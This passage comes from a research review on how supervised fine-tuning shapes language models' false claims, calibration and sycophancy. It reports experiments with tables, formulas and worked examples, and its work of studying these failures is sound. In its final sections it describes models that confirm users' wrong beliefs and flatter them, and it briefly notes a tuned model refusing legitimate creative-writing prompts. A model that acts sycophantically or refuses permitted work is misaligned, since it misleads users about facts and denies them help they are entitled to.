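The effect is far from linear. Training on answers with half their claims unknown to the model did about as much damage as training on answers with all their claims unknown, and nearly all the improvement came as the share of known claims rose from 50% to 100%. The experiment doesn't show where in that range the change occurs, which matters because about 79% of the claims in the original Open Assistant answers were known. A model trained on those answers had 36.0% of its biography claims supported and refused to write about four people. That looks like the result at the 50% end, although its training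 set was larger and lacked the added refusals.

All three models trained on the same number of refusals. The model whose other training answers contained only known claims refused to answer about 214 people, while the model trained on answers in which half the claims were unknown refused for only 13. Examples of refusal apparently have little effect if the remaining examples train the model to go beyond what it knows. This result fits the view that SFT teaches the model to guess better than it fits the view that facts interfere with each other, because interference gives no obvious reason for refusals to drop.

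The improvement looks larger on FActScore, a common measure of factual accuracy. FActScore averages the share of supported claims across all the biographies, and this study counts a refusal as 100% supported. The model trained on known claims scored 69.9%, and the half-and-half model scored 38.7%. Without refusals, the scores fall to about 47% and 37%, so roughly two-thirds of the gap came from refusing. Some of the remaining gap may have come from refusing the hardest cases, since the refusals in the study's main comparison were mostly for people about whom standard SFT had given false answers.

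The model trained only on known claims also covered less, giving 37% fewer supported claims about the 500 people than the half-and-half model. The comparison has a smaller problem too, because the training answers averaged 16.5 claims in the 100% set and 12.6 in the 0% set. Becker and colleagues ran this test on one model and one dataset.

Questions about things that don't exist measure invented answers more directly, because the only right response is to decline. On questions about made-up concepts, the standard SFT model refused 44% of the time and the Recall Rewrite model 66%. But the Recall Rewrite model also refused more questions that it should have answered. On a separate instruction-following test, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, and most of those 30 were requests for creative writing.

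### Other changes to the training data and the loss

Having the pretrained model write its own training answers might keep out claims the model doesn't know. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for instructions that call for facts. The pretrained model writes each answer after seeing several similar prompts with human answers. All other instructions keep their human answers. The full method adds a stage of preference training that also rewards accuracy.

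UNIT keeps the human answers but removes claims to which the pretrained model assigns a low probability. Evidence Rewrite, another method from Becker and colleagues, starts from the pretrained model's own answers and removes any claim that Wikipedia doesn't support. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on each kind of data and tested each resulting model on the same 500 biographies. The number of false claims in the table follows from the two columns before it.

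| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share supported | False claims (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 9,000 |
| FLAME (SFT stage) | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 9,800 |
| UNIT | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 6,100 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 5,000 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 2,000 |

FLAME gave no improvement, perhaps because training on the pretrained model's own answers also reinforces the falsehoods in them. UNIT did better than its middle rank in the table suggests, because it removed about a third of the false claims and almost no true ones. Recall Rewrite removed more than three-quarters of the false claims, but also half of the true ones.

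Standard SFT produced about 18 false claims per person and Recall Rewrite about four, so the ceiling on false claims from a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ would fall from about 36 to about eight. But a proxy that rewards detail would rank refusals last. If the model refused a prompt only some of the time, the quantilizer would tend to discard the refusals, and the actual number of false claims could approach the ceiling.

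In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) report partly more favourable results for FLAME. They rebuilt both of its stages with a 70-billion-parameter model and reproduced the gain in accuracy on biographies, but not the claim that FLAME doesn't reduce helpfulness. A judge preferred the FLAME model to a conventionally trained one in 38% of comparisons, against 51% in the original study. These results don't contradict the table above, which covers only FLAME's SFT stage on a much smaller model.

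Another option is to relabel unknown questions with "I don't know", as in the trivia experiments. R-Tuning applies the same idea by training the model to express uncertainty about questions it got wrong before fine-tuning. A single label is too crude for long answers, because most of them mix claims the model knows with claims it doesn't. Recall Rewrite can be seen as a finer version that refuses only when there is little else left to say.

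Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, change the loss instead. An automated step marks the factual parts of each training answer and scores how poorly supported each sentence is. At a token in a doubtful sentence, the loss gains a penalty proportional to

$$-\log(1 - p),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. The penalty is 0.7 at a probability of 50% and 4.6 at 99%, so it mainly discourages near-certainty. It applies only if the token is already the model's first choice and would remain so with less probability. The model can therefore become less sure of a doubtful claim without switching to a different one.

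The gains were small. The average over three factual tests rose from 74.0 to 74.5 for Qwen3 4B, from 73.0 to 75.7 for Qwen3 8B and from 71.5 to 72.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. The smallest model scored between 73.6 and 74.1 at three other penalty strengths, about the same as with standard SFT, so its gain may be noise. All three tests also depend on reference text, such as retrieved passages, so they measure how well a model uses evidence more than what it can recall. On the same tests, SEAL, which teaches a special rejection token, raised Qwen3 8B's score by two points but didn't help the other two models.

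### Whether later training repairs the damage

Later training might remove the false claims, and we can test this directly with the OLMo 3 checkpoints. After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter model goes through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it to favour the better of two answers, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that pass an automatic check.

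Becker and colleagues found that the share of supported biography claims rose from 30.7% after SFT to 45.7% after DPO and 51.8% after RLVR. Refusals rose from nine to 200 and then 229. The number of supported claims didn't fall, while the number of false ones dropped from about 10,500 to 4,500. For this task, later training repaired much of any harm SFT had caused, or prevented errors that the pretrained model would have made too.

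On WildHalu, the same stages barely changed the share of supported claims, which was 77.9% after SFT, 76.6% after DPO and 78.5% after RLVR. The model still refused only 29 of the 500 subjects after RLVR. It seems to have learned to decline to write biographies of people it knew little about, without becoming more accurate on other subjects. Recall Rewrite reached 82.7% on WildHalu from the same pretrained model with SFT alone.

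Later training can also make a model less accurate. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with the related models DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 2.5 32B, which don't use extended reasoning. Both reasoning models made more false claims on all six tests of long answers. On average, 38.3% of QwQ-32B's claims were correct, compared with 51.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B. QwQ-32B gave more detail, which might explain some of the difference, but DeepSeek-R1 was less accurate than DeepSeek-V3 even though it gave less detail.

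Even training aimed at accuracy doesn't reliably help. Amatya and colleagues applied five such methods to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a fully post-trained model, and tested them all in the same way. Apart from two results on long answers, none significantly improved on the original model. One method's reward counted any supported claim, whether or not it answered the prompt, and 36% of the resulting biographies contained irrelevant claims. Removing irrelevant claims lowered measured accuracy by 4 to 15 points across the methods that gave long answers. A method can therefore improve its score by adding true statements the user didn't ask for.

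### Comparing SFT with a well-prompted pretrained model

Apart from the Alpaca test, these comparisons are between fine-tuned models, so they show that SFT could be improved but don't show that it did harm. Testing for harm would require a pretrained model, prompted with worked examples so that it answers questions properly, to be compared with its own SFT version on the same open-ended questions.

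Lin and colleagues made a small comparison of this kind with Llama 2 7B. They fine-tuned it to write biographies of 500 people and tested it on 183 others. They trained one model on biographies that the pretrained model had written by itself, and another on biographies that the pretrained model had written using retrieved documents, which made them more accurate.

| Model | Share of facts supported | True facts per biography | False facts per biography |
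|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, with worked examples | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Pretrained, also with retrieved documents | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on its own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with documents | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |

Training on the better answers made the model less accurate, as the behaviour cloning argument predicts. The model learned to write as though it had the documents, and it wrote about 8% more false facts per biography than the pretrained model. SFT on the model's own biographies also lowered the share of supported facts, but only because the model stated fewer true facts, while the number of false ones barely changed.

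Preference training widened the gap, and its effect depended on the source of the answers it favoured. When Lin and colleagues used DPO to favour biographies written with access to documents over those written without it, the share of supported facts fell to 23.5%, with 34.9 false facts per biography. When DPO favoured the more accurate of the model's own biographies, the share rose to 41.6%, slightly above the pretrained model's.

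This is evidence that SFT can leave a model worse than the one it came from, but the loss is small, the model dates from 2023, and the training data contained only biographies. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) gives a broader comparison. With three worked examples in its prompt, the pretrained Mistral 7B received an average quality score of 4.63, compared with 4.44 for its official instruction-tuned version, and it scored higher on every aspect of quality. In one case the instruction-tuned version wrongly denied that Facebook had changed its name. However, a general quality score doesn't measure how many false claims a model makes, and a single forgotten fact doesn't show how often instruction tuning makes a model forget what it knew.

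A more decisive test would compare a current pretrained model with checkpoints fine-tuned on ordinary instruction data, saved before any preference training. Researchers would first sort subjects by what the pretrained model knows, then ask both models for answers of similar length and count the true claims, false claims and refusals. They would also need to vary the worked examples in the prompt, since confident examples can encourage guessing just as SFT can. If the fine-tuned model made more false claims about subjects the pretrained model knew, that would point to forgetting, while more false claims about unknown subjects would point to guessing.

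## Whether fine-tuning makes models overconfident

A false answer does less damage if it comes with a warning that it may be wrong, because the reader then knows to check it. Most studies since 2023 have found that tuned models give their answers higher probabilities than their accuracy supports, and the better-controlled experiments show that SFT alone can cause this. The evidence on the confidence models state in words is mixed, and there is very little on how confidently they word ordinary answers, which is what users see.

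### Measuring calibration

A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, usually ten bins that are each 10 percentage points wide. They then compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

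$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

The Brier score does without bins. It averages the squared gap between the confidence $f_i$ in each answer and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2.$$

Lower is better on both measures. Suppose a model answers ten questions, five with 90% confidence and five with 60% confidence, and gets three right in each bin. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.3 in the 90% bin, which holds half the answers, and matches it in the 60% bin, so the ECE is 0.15. For the Brier score, the squared gaps in the 90% bin are 0.01 for each right answer and 0.81 for each wrong one, and in the 60% bin they are 0.16 and 0.36. The ten squared gaps add up to 2.85, so the Brier score, which is their average, is 0.285.

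The table compares this model with two others that also get six of the ten answers right.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% in five answers (three right), 60% in five (three right) | 0.15 | 0.285 |
| 60% in all ten (six right) | 0 | 0.240 |
| 80% in five (four right), 40% in five (two right) | 0 | 0.200 |

A model that is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time has a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. Unlike ECE, the Brier score rewards a model for being more confident when it is right.

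Researchers also measure confidence in different ways. Some use the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. Others ask the model how sure it is and record the percentage or phrase it gives. A user in an ordinary chat usually sees neither and has to judge from whether the answer includes words like "probably". For example, a model could assign Prague a probability of 30%, report 90% confidence when asked, and still write only "She was born in Prague."

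### Pretrained models and their chat versions

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six pretrained models with their released chat versions on the MMLU exam questions. The models came from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, and the researchers read confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters. They tested each chat version with the same plain prompt as the pretrained model, and again with the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. These are the averages over the six pairs:

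| Model and prompt | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, plain prompt | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Chat version, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Chat version, chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and more than tripled ECE, raising it by 13.1 points. The template added another 2.7 points to ECE. The paper reports these changes as percentages rather than percentage points. The gain in accuracy doesn't make up for the overconfidence, because the Brier score, which improves with accuracy, still got worse in all six pairs.

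The smaller Gemma 3 model changed most. Its ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.38 with the plain prompt while its accuracy rose from 49% to 57%, which implies an average confidence of about 95%. (The paper describes scoring all four options, but its highest Brier scores are too large for that method, so these figures probably cover only the chosen answer.)

The chat template may add to overconfidence by marking the answer as the model's own. When the researchers moved the same answer from the assistant's turn to the user's, average confidence in it fell by 16 to 27 points, depending on how they measured it.

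They then asked the models to state their confidence in each of the four options. The average ECE of the stated percentages was 0.39 for the pretrained models, 0.55 for the chat versions with a plain prompt and 0.61 with the template.

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, got a different result for stated confidence. They compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on three multiple-choice tests. The ECE of the token probabilities rose in all nine comparisons, from an average of 0.05 to 0.13. But the ECE of stated confidence fell in six of the nine, and on average from 0.31 to 0.25.

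Unlike the other study, Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the answer the model had chosen. This matters because a model that always claims to be 90% sure would have an ECE of 0.65 if it rated all four options, since only one in four is right. Its ECE would be 0.08 if it rated only its own answers and 82% of them were right.

ECE also counts underconfidence as heavily as overconfidence. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, both versions of Llama got 82% right. The pretrained version stated an average confidence of 49% and the tuned version 90%, so tuning improved the ECE by replacing large underconfidence with smaller overconfidence. On MMLU, average stated confidence rose from 48% to 92% while accuracy rose only from 64% to 68%, and the ECE got worse. The tuned models stated higher confidence in every comparison, though the error in their confidence was not consistently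 larger. This matters if overconfidence does more harm than underconfidence.

### Separating SFT from later training

Most of the tuned models in these pairs have also had preference or reinforcement learning. Reviews often treat the stages together. For example, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes poor calibration to both instruction tuning and reinforcement learning.

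Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue in *Know When You're Wrong* that overconfidence comes from the training stages after SFT. The SFT loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, as the perfect imitator's did in the composer example. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model for concentrating probability on the answer that scores best, even if it is only slightly better than the others. In their experiments, further SFT on seven tasks reduced the average ECE of the chat version of Qwen3 4B on those tasks from 0.163 to 0.034, while reinforcement learning and DPO made its confidence less reliable.

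This shows that SFT can repair calibration, but the conditions were favourable. The training data covered the same tasks as the tests and included practice at judging whether an answer was correct. Xie and colleagues' argument also requires training data that represent the task, and general instruction data may not represent a factual quiz.

In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three pretrained models on general instruction data, with no later training. They tested the models on GlobalMMLU, which has the same exam questions in 42 languages. The table shows the results of training on the Tülu 3 instruction data.

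| Model | Accuracy before SFT | Accuracy after SFT | ECE before SFT | ECE after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 32.6% | 35.9% | 0.051 | 0.185 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.4% | 39.1% | 0.041 | 0.066 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.1% | 44.0% | 0.023 | 0.073 |

SFT alone made calibration worse in all three models, though much less in Mistral than in Gemma. Confidence also rose in languages missing from the instruction data, such as Yoruba, where accuracy did not change. The one exception was Mistral on a harder test, MMLU-ProX, where its expected calibration error (ECE) improved from 0.150 to 0.129.

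Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, found a larger effect with Dolly, a version of the pretrained model Pythia fine-tuned on instructions. The task was to decide whether a sentence from a medical abstract claimed a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship. Every version of Pythia and Dolly scored about 25% or less, no better than chance. Pythia gave the options nearly equal probabilities, while Dolly favored some over others. Fine-tuning raised ECE from 0.13 to 0.36 in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.15 to 0.56 in the 12-billion-parameter one. Accuracy fell slightly in both, so the greater confidence did not reflect better answers.

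These studies used multiple-choice questions. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, let models write their own answers to 22,267 trivia questions and counted an answer as confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. They tested the published checkpoints of Tülu 3, a model built from Llama 3.1 8B, which allows us to separate the contributions of each stage:

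| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 6.5% | 0.3% (63 answers) | 4% |
| SFT | 13.3% | 1.2% (258) | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% (621) | 12% |
| RLVR | 24.6% | 3.8% (852) | 13% |

SFT quadrupled the number of confident errors and doubled the chance that a confident answer was wrong. But it accounts for only about a quarter of the total rise in confident errors, with the rest due to DPO and reinforcement learning. This supports Xie and colleagues' claim that later training does more damage, at least in this model, but contradicts it if they mean that ordinary SFT does none.

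The 95% threshold overstates these models' confidence because it applies to the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A three-token answer that just meets the threshold has an overall probability of about 86%. The increase from stage to stage is more informative than the absolute level.

The same study includes an apparent exception. In the Zephyr models, which are built from Mistral 7B, confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT and then rose to 655 after DPO. The SFT version answered in whole sentences of about ten tokens, and ordinary words such as "official" lowered the average probability. At a threshold of 80%, the SFT version made slightly more confident errors than the pretrained model (1,473 against 1,341). The researchers also point to a drop in uncertainty about the first token, but the first token of a whole sentence may just be "The". The paper's tables are inconsistent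 about whether post-training raised or lowered Mistral's accuracy, so its counts need replication.

### Training on a single answer

The SFT loss rewards matching the data, yet it makes models overconfident, possibly because each training example has a single answer. The loss on a demonstrated token keeps falling until the model gives it a probability of 100%, even if the demonstrator could reasonably have written something else. The perfect imitator learned from many similar composers with different birthplaces, but a real training set may contain only one of them. The developer usually trains on that example several times, so the model can lower its loss by becoming certain of its answer.

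Label smoothing removes the incentive to reach 100%. It replaces the single target with a mixture of the demonstrated token $y$ and an even spread over all $K$ tokens in the vocabulary:

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[(1-\beta)\,\mathbf{1}\{k=y\} + \frac{\beta}{K}\right]\log p_\theta(k).$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{k=y\}$ is 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for every other token. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a vocabulary of 256,000, the loss is lowest when the demonstrated token has a probability of just over 90%. If the probability rises above that, training pushes it back down.

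In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) trained three models on three instruction datasets, with and without label smoothing. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU, first with ordinary SFT and then with label smoothing.

| Instruction data | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.343 → 0.125 |
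| Tülu 3 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.341 → 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | 0.071 → 0.014 | 0.038 → 0.016 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Smoothing reduced the error every time and changed accuracy by about one point at most. In the multilingual experiments, it cut Llama's error after Tülu 3 training from 0.073 to 0.038, closer to the pretrained model's 0.023. These results support the single-answer explanation, since the runs differed only in the training target.

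Smoothing helped the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 much less. Huang, Lu and Zeng explain that a small model with a large vocabulary has trouble concentrating its probability on one token, so smoothing has less overconfidence to remove.

The method also sets the same 90% target for a fact the model can already recall and for one it can't, and it spreads the other 10% evenly over the whole vocabulary instead of over plausible alternatives. This can improve ECE a great deal without making the model better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The self-distillation penalty that Kaplan and colleagues used to prevent forgetting should preserve more of the pretrained model's uncertainty, because it pulls each probability towards a teacher's estimate instead of an even spread. However, they did not test its effect on calibration.

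### Narrow and repetitive data

The choice of instruction data also affects calibration. In the table above, Alpaca left Mistral and Llama with the largest errors. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, had already found that Alpaca harmed the calibration of LLaMA 7B more than an equal-sized sample from Open Assistant did. They tested the model on ordinary text, on names in Wikipedia articles and on MMLU. After one epoch of Open Assistant data, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than before fine-tuning, but its calibration worsened with further training.

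Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca is too repetitive. Its makers had a GPT-3 model expand 175 seed tasks into 52,000 examples, whereas thousands of volunteers wrote the Open Assistant conversations. When the answers were mapped by meaning, Alpaca's formed tight clusters and Open Assistant's were spread more evenly. However, the datasets also differ in who wrote them and in style, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of repetition.

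Huang, Lu and Zeng offer a theoretical reason why repetition might matter. They cite an upper bound on calibration error outside the training data. This bound becomes looser as the model's internal features become more correlated, and earlier work found that fine-tuning makes features less diverse. A looser bound allows more error but doesn't show that the error occurs. Narrow data can't be the whole explanation either, because Tülu 3's SFT data is a curated mixture of about 940,000 examples, and training on it still quadrupled the number of confident errors.

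Zhu and colleagues also found that LoRA left models better calibrated than updating every parameter on the same data. With LoRA, extra epochs often changed ECE by only about 0.001. This is consistent with either repetition or single-answer targets being the problem, because LoRA limits how far the model can move towards any training set.

Reinforcement learning did little further harm in their experiments, unlike in the Tülu 3 results. They started from a model that fine-tuning on Alpaca had already made overconfident, and they again trained it with LoRA. Both choices could have limited the harm.

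### Demonstrations without hedges

Fine-tuning could make a model sound too sure even if its token probabilities stayed the same, because the model copies the unhedged wording of the contractors' demonstrations along with the answers.

SFT can also teach models to express uncertainty if the training answers include hedges. In *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024) measured a model's confidence in its predictions, then trained it on answers whose hedges matched that confidence. The trained model's hedges were well calibrated, especially in answers that made a single claim. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports that most models hedge poorly by default and that either explicit prompting or SFT improves their hedging.

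*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) comes closest to changing only the hedging. Its method takes the model's own answers, estimates the model's confidence in each claim, and adds a phrase expressing that confidence without changing the claim. The model is then trained on the hedged answers. Because the claims come from the model, the training data avoids the new facts that complicate most SFT experiments.

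These methods show what models can learn from good demonstrations, but not how much of the overconfidence in ordinary models comes from demonstrations without hedges. To measure that, researchers could fine-tune three copies of one pretrained model on the same answers. The first copy's answers would have no hedges, the second's would have hedges that match the pretrained model's confidence, and the third's would have those same hedges shuffled at random. Kang and colleagues made a similar comparison for refusals, and found that a model learned when to refuse only if the refusals in its training data were for questions it couldn't answer.

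The researchers would then compare every copy with the pretrained model on token probabilities, stated confidence and the wording of ordinary answers. If single-answer targets cause the overconfidence, token probabilities should rise too far in every copy, and label smoothing should reduce the rise. If the style of the training answers determines how certain a model sounds, the copy trained without hedges should sound the most certain, and only the copy trained with matched hedges should hedge more when it is wrong.

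### What higher token probabilities change

Most of this evidence relies on the probabilities that models assign to answer letters in multiple-choice tests. Users never see these probabilities, and the results may carry over poorly to written answers. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests, the chat template accounted for less than a fifth of the rise in ECE. In *The Alignment Paradox*, where models wrote their own answers, removing the template eliminated 49% of the increase in confident errors for Mistral 7B, 66% for Qwen3 8B and 85% for Llama 3 8B. *The Alignment Paradox* attributes most of the overconfidence to changes in the models' parameters, but its counts support that for Mistral at best.

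For models that reason before answering, the result also depends on when researchers measure confidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that a model trained with reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it began to reason, but its confidence after reasoning was the most useful for picking out reliable answers. SFT taught models to reason in similar, teacher-like ways, which may have made it harder to tell right attempts from wrong ones by their confidence.

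Token probabilities still affect users indirectly, because the model samples its answers from them. *The Alignment Paradox* resampled confident errors from the chat version of Mistral 7B at a moderate level of randomness, and found that 68% of the samples repeated the same error and only 7% gave the right answer. A user who asks again to check an answer would often get the same mistake. Proskurina and colleagues similarly found, in all nine comparisons, that a tuned model's explanations for an answer resembled one another more than a pretrained model's did.

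This concentration can reduce the number of false answers. In the composer example, a model that picks a city by sampling from calibrated probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% is right 38% of the time, while one that always names the most likely city is right 50% of the time.

The harm occurs on questions where the model's most likely answer is wrong. Suppose the composer was born in Prague, the pretrained model gives Prague a probability of 30%, and a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ uses a proxy that ranks Prague first and Vienna second. Prague fills the top tenth of the distribution, so the quantilizer always returns the right answer. If fine-tuning raises Vienna to 96% and cuts Prague to 3%, the top tenth contains 3 percentage points of Prague and 7 of Vienna, and the same quantilizer returns the wrong city 70% of the time.

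## Whether demonstrations teach sycophancy

A model that can answer a question correctly may still give a wrong answer if the user seems to believe that answer. Researchers often blame preference training for this, because people tend to like answers that agree with them. But SFT can also teach sycophancy, even though its loss has no term for pleasing the user. In open models that researchers have followed through training, much of the sycophancy is present before preference training starts. How much of it SFT adds is less clear, because some appears before SFT and different tests give conflicting results for the same models.

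### Counting switched answers

Researchers usually test for sycophancy by asking a model each question twice, once plainly and once with an opinion from the user, such as "I think the answer is B". Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right when asked plainly. The user then suggests a wrong answer to each of those 80, and the model switches to it 20 times, a switch rate of 25%. Some of these switches may have little to do with the user's opinion. If five of them also happen when the prompt instead includes only the sentence "One of the listed options is B", the opinion accounts for the other 15, or 19% of the 80.

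This control makes a big difference. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that mentioning an option moved models towards it a third to three quarters as far as a user insisting on it did.

The switch rate also depends on how firmly the model held its original answer. Let $\hat a$ be that answer, $x$ the one the user suggests, and $p_0$ the model's probabilities when asked plainly. Yao and colleagues define

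$$\text{gap}_0 = \log p_0(\hat a) - \log p_0(x), \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \text{gap}_s,$$

where $\text{gap}_s$ is the same difference once the prompt includes the opinion. The model can switch to $x$ only if the push is at least as large as the original gap.

Suppose a pretrained model gives the right option a probability of 70% and the option the user suggests 20%, a gap of 1.25 in natural log probability. After fine-tuning, it gives them 97% and 1%, a gap of 4.57. If the user's opinion reduces the gap by 2 in both cases, only the pretrained model switches to the suggested option. Overconfidence can therefore hide sycophancy. Yao and colleagues found that post-training made a model's lead for its own answer about two to 20 times as large.

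The bound on a quantilizer's expected harm depends on the prompt. A model that rarely gives a particular false answer when asked plainly may often give it to a user who already believes it, and a developer who tests only plain questions would miss this.

### Early evidence from 2022 and 2023

Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a description of a user's background and views, followed by a question about politics, philosophy or language research with two possible answers. None of the questions had an agreed answer, so a model unaffected by the description should match the user's view about half the time. Large pretrained models matched it much more often, and, as Yao and colleagues recount, reinforcement learning neither increased nor removed this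 tendency.

In 2023 a blogger writing as nostalgebraist reran the language research questions on OpenAI's models and got a different result. The pretrained models davinci and davinci-002 each agreed with the user about 54% of the time. In an earlier run, davinci had agreed 49% of the time and a version with SFT 53%, so SFT made little difference there. But text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained on demonstrations and highly rated model outputs without reinforcement learning, agreed 95% of the time. Its predecessor, text-davinci-001, agreed only 60% of the time after the same type of training, so the type of training alone can't explain text-davinci-002's high rate.

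*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) made a cleaner comparison between Google's pretrained PaLM models and Flan-PaLM, the versions with instruction tuning but no reinforcement learning. Both were given 1,000 questions from each of the three subjects. Tuning increased agreement with the user at every model size. The 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM repeated the user's opinion 26% more often than PaLM did. Agreement also rose with size, by 19.8% between the 8-billion and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM. When the researchers removed the user's opinion, the models had no preference for the answers that would have matched it.

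They also wrote 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Every Flan-PaLM model except the smallest rejected nearly all of them when the prompt included no user opinion, but tended to accept them when the user agreed with them. In the published example, the user claims to be a professor of mathematics, so some of the effect may be deference to expertise. The researchers report this test only for Flan-PaLM, so it doesn't show whether SFT caused the problem.

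### Learning from users who are right

Wei and colleagues suggest that instruction data may not teach a model to tell a user's opinions from their instructions. When contractors write demonstrations that follow a user's request, they usually accept the user's claims too. If a user asks for three reasons why a product is popular, the contractor lists them without questioning whether the product is popular.

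Behaviour cloning could also teach agreement, the same way it teaches guessing. Suppose that users in the training data state beliefs that are true 95% of the time, and that contractors correct the false ones. A model that can't tell which beliefs are false would learn to agree 95% of the time, and would do so even on a sycophancy test where every belief is false. On facts the model knows, it could lower its loss further by learning to correct mistaken users. But if the users in the training data are never wrong, always agreeing doesn't raise the model's loss, even on facts it knows.

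Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this last case in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned Gemma 2B Instruct, a small chat model, on greatest-common-divisor problems. In every example, the user proposed a correct solution, and the demonstration praised the user, confirmed the solution and then worked through it. None of the demonstrations endorsed a mistake, but training on them led the model to confirm wrong solutions too.

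The researchers reduced this effect by adding a sentence to the training prompts that told the model the user was correct, then leaving it out at test time. The sentence accounts for the agreement in the training examples, so training does less to make the model agree in general. The wording mattered, and "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Adding instructions to praise the user during training reduced the praise in the model's answers at test time, but most of these instructions did not reduce its agreement with mistakes. Flattery and agreement can therefore change separately, even when a model learns both from the same examples.

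SFT can also teach a model to disagree with users. Wei and colleagues turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true and false claims, and added a user who agreed or disagreed with each claim regardless of whether it was true. After 1,000 more training steps on this data mixed with ordinary instruction data, the Flan-PaLM models repeated users' opinions 4.7% to 10% less often. The larger models also went back to rejecting nearly all the false sums, although the new data contained no mathematics, but the smallest model accepted all of them.

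This worked only when the model could already judge the claims correctly. The researchers removed claims that a model had misjudged when no user opinion was present. Without this step, the 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically on the false sums. They explain that if a model can't classify a claim as true or false, it can't distinguish correct demonstrations from random agreement and disagreement.

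### Friendly answers

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, changed the tone of the demonstrations. They collected 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations and had the model's answer in each pair rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They then fine-tuned five chat models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1, on the rewritten answers.

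On plain questions, the warm models had an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the originals. When the user stated a false belief, the difference was 11 points. Most of the 11-point increase was therefore a general loss of accuracy, and about 4 points came from greater agreement with the user. The difference also grew when users said they were sad.

Two of the models were also trained on cold versions of the same answers. Their error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so the warm style, not SFT in general, caused the damage. Instructing the original models to be warm had a similar but weaker effect. This suggests that they already associated warmth with agreement, perhaps from pretraining or earlier tuning, and that SFT strengthened the association. If so, friendly demonstrations could make a model more sycophantic even if they contain no agreement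 with false beliefs.

### What preference training adds

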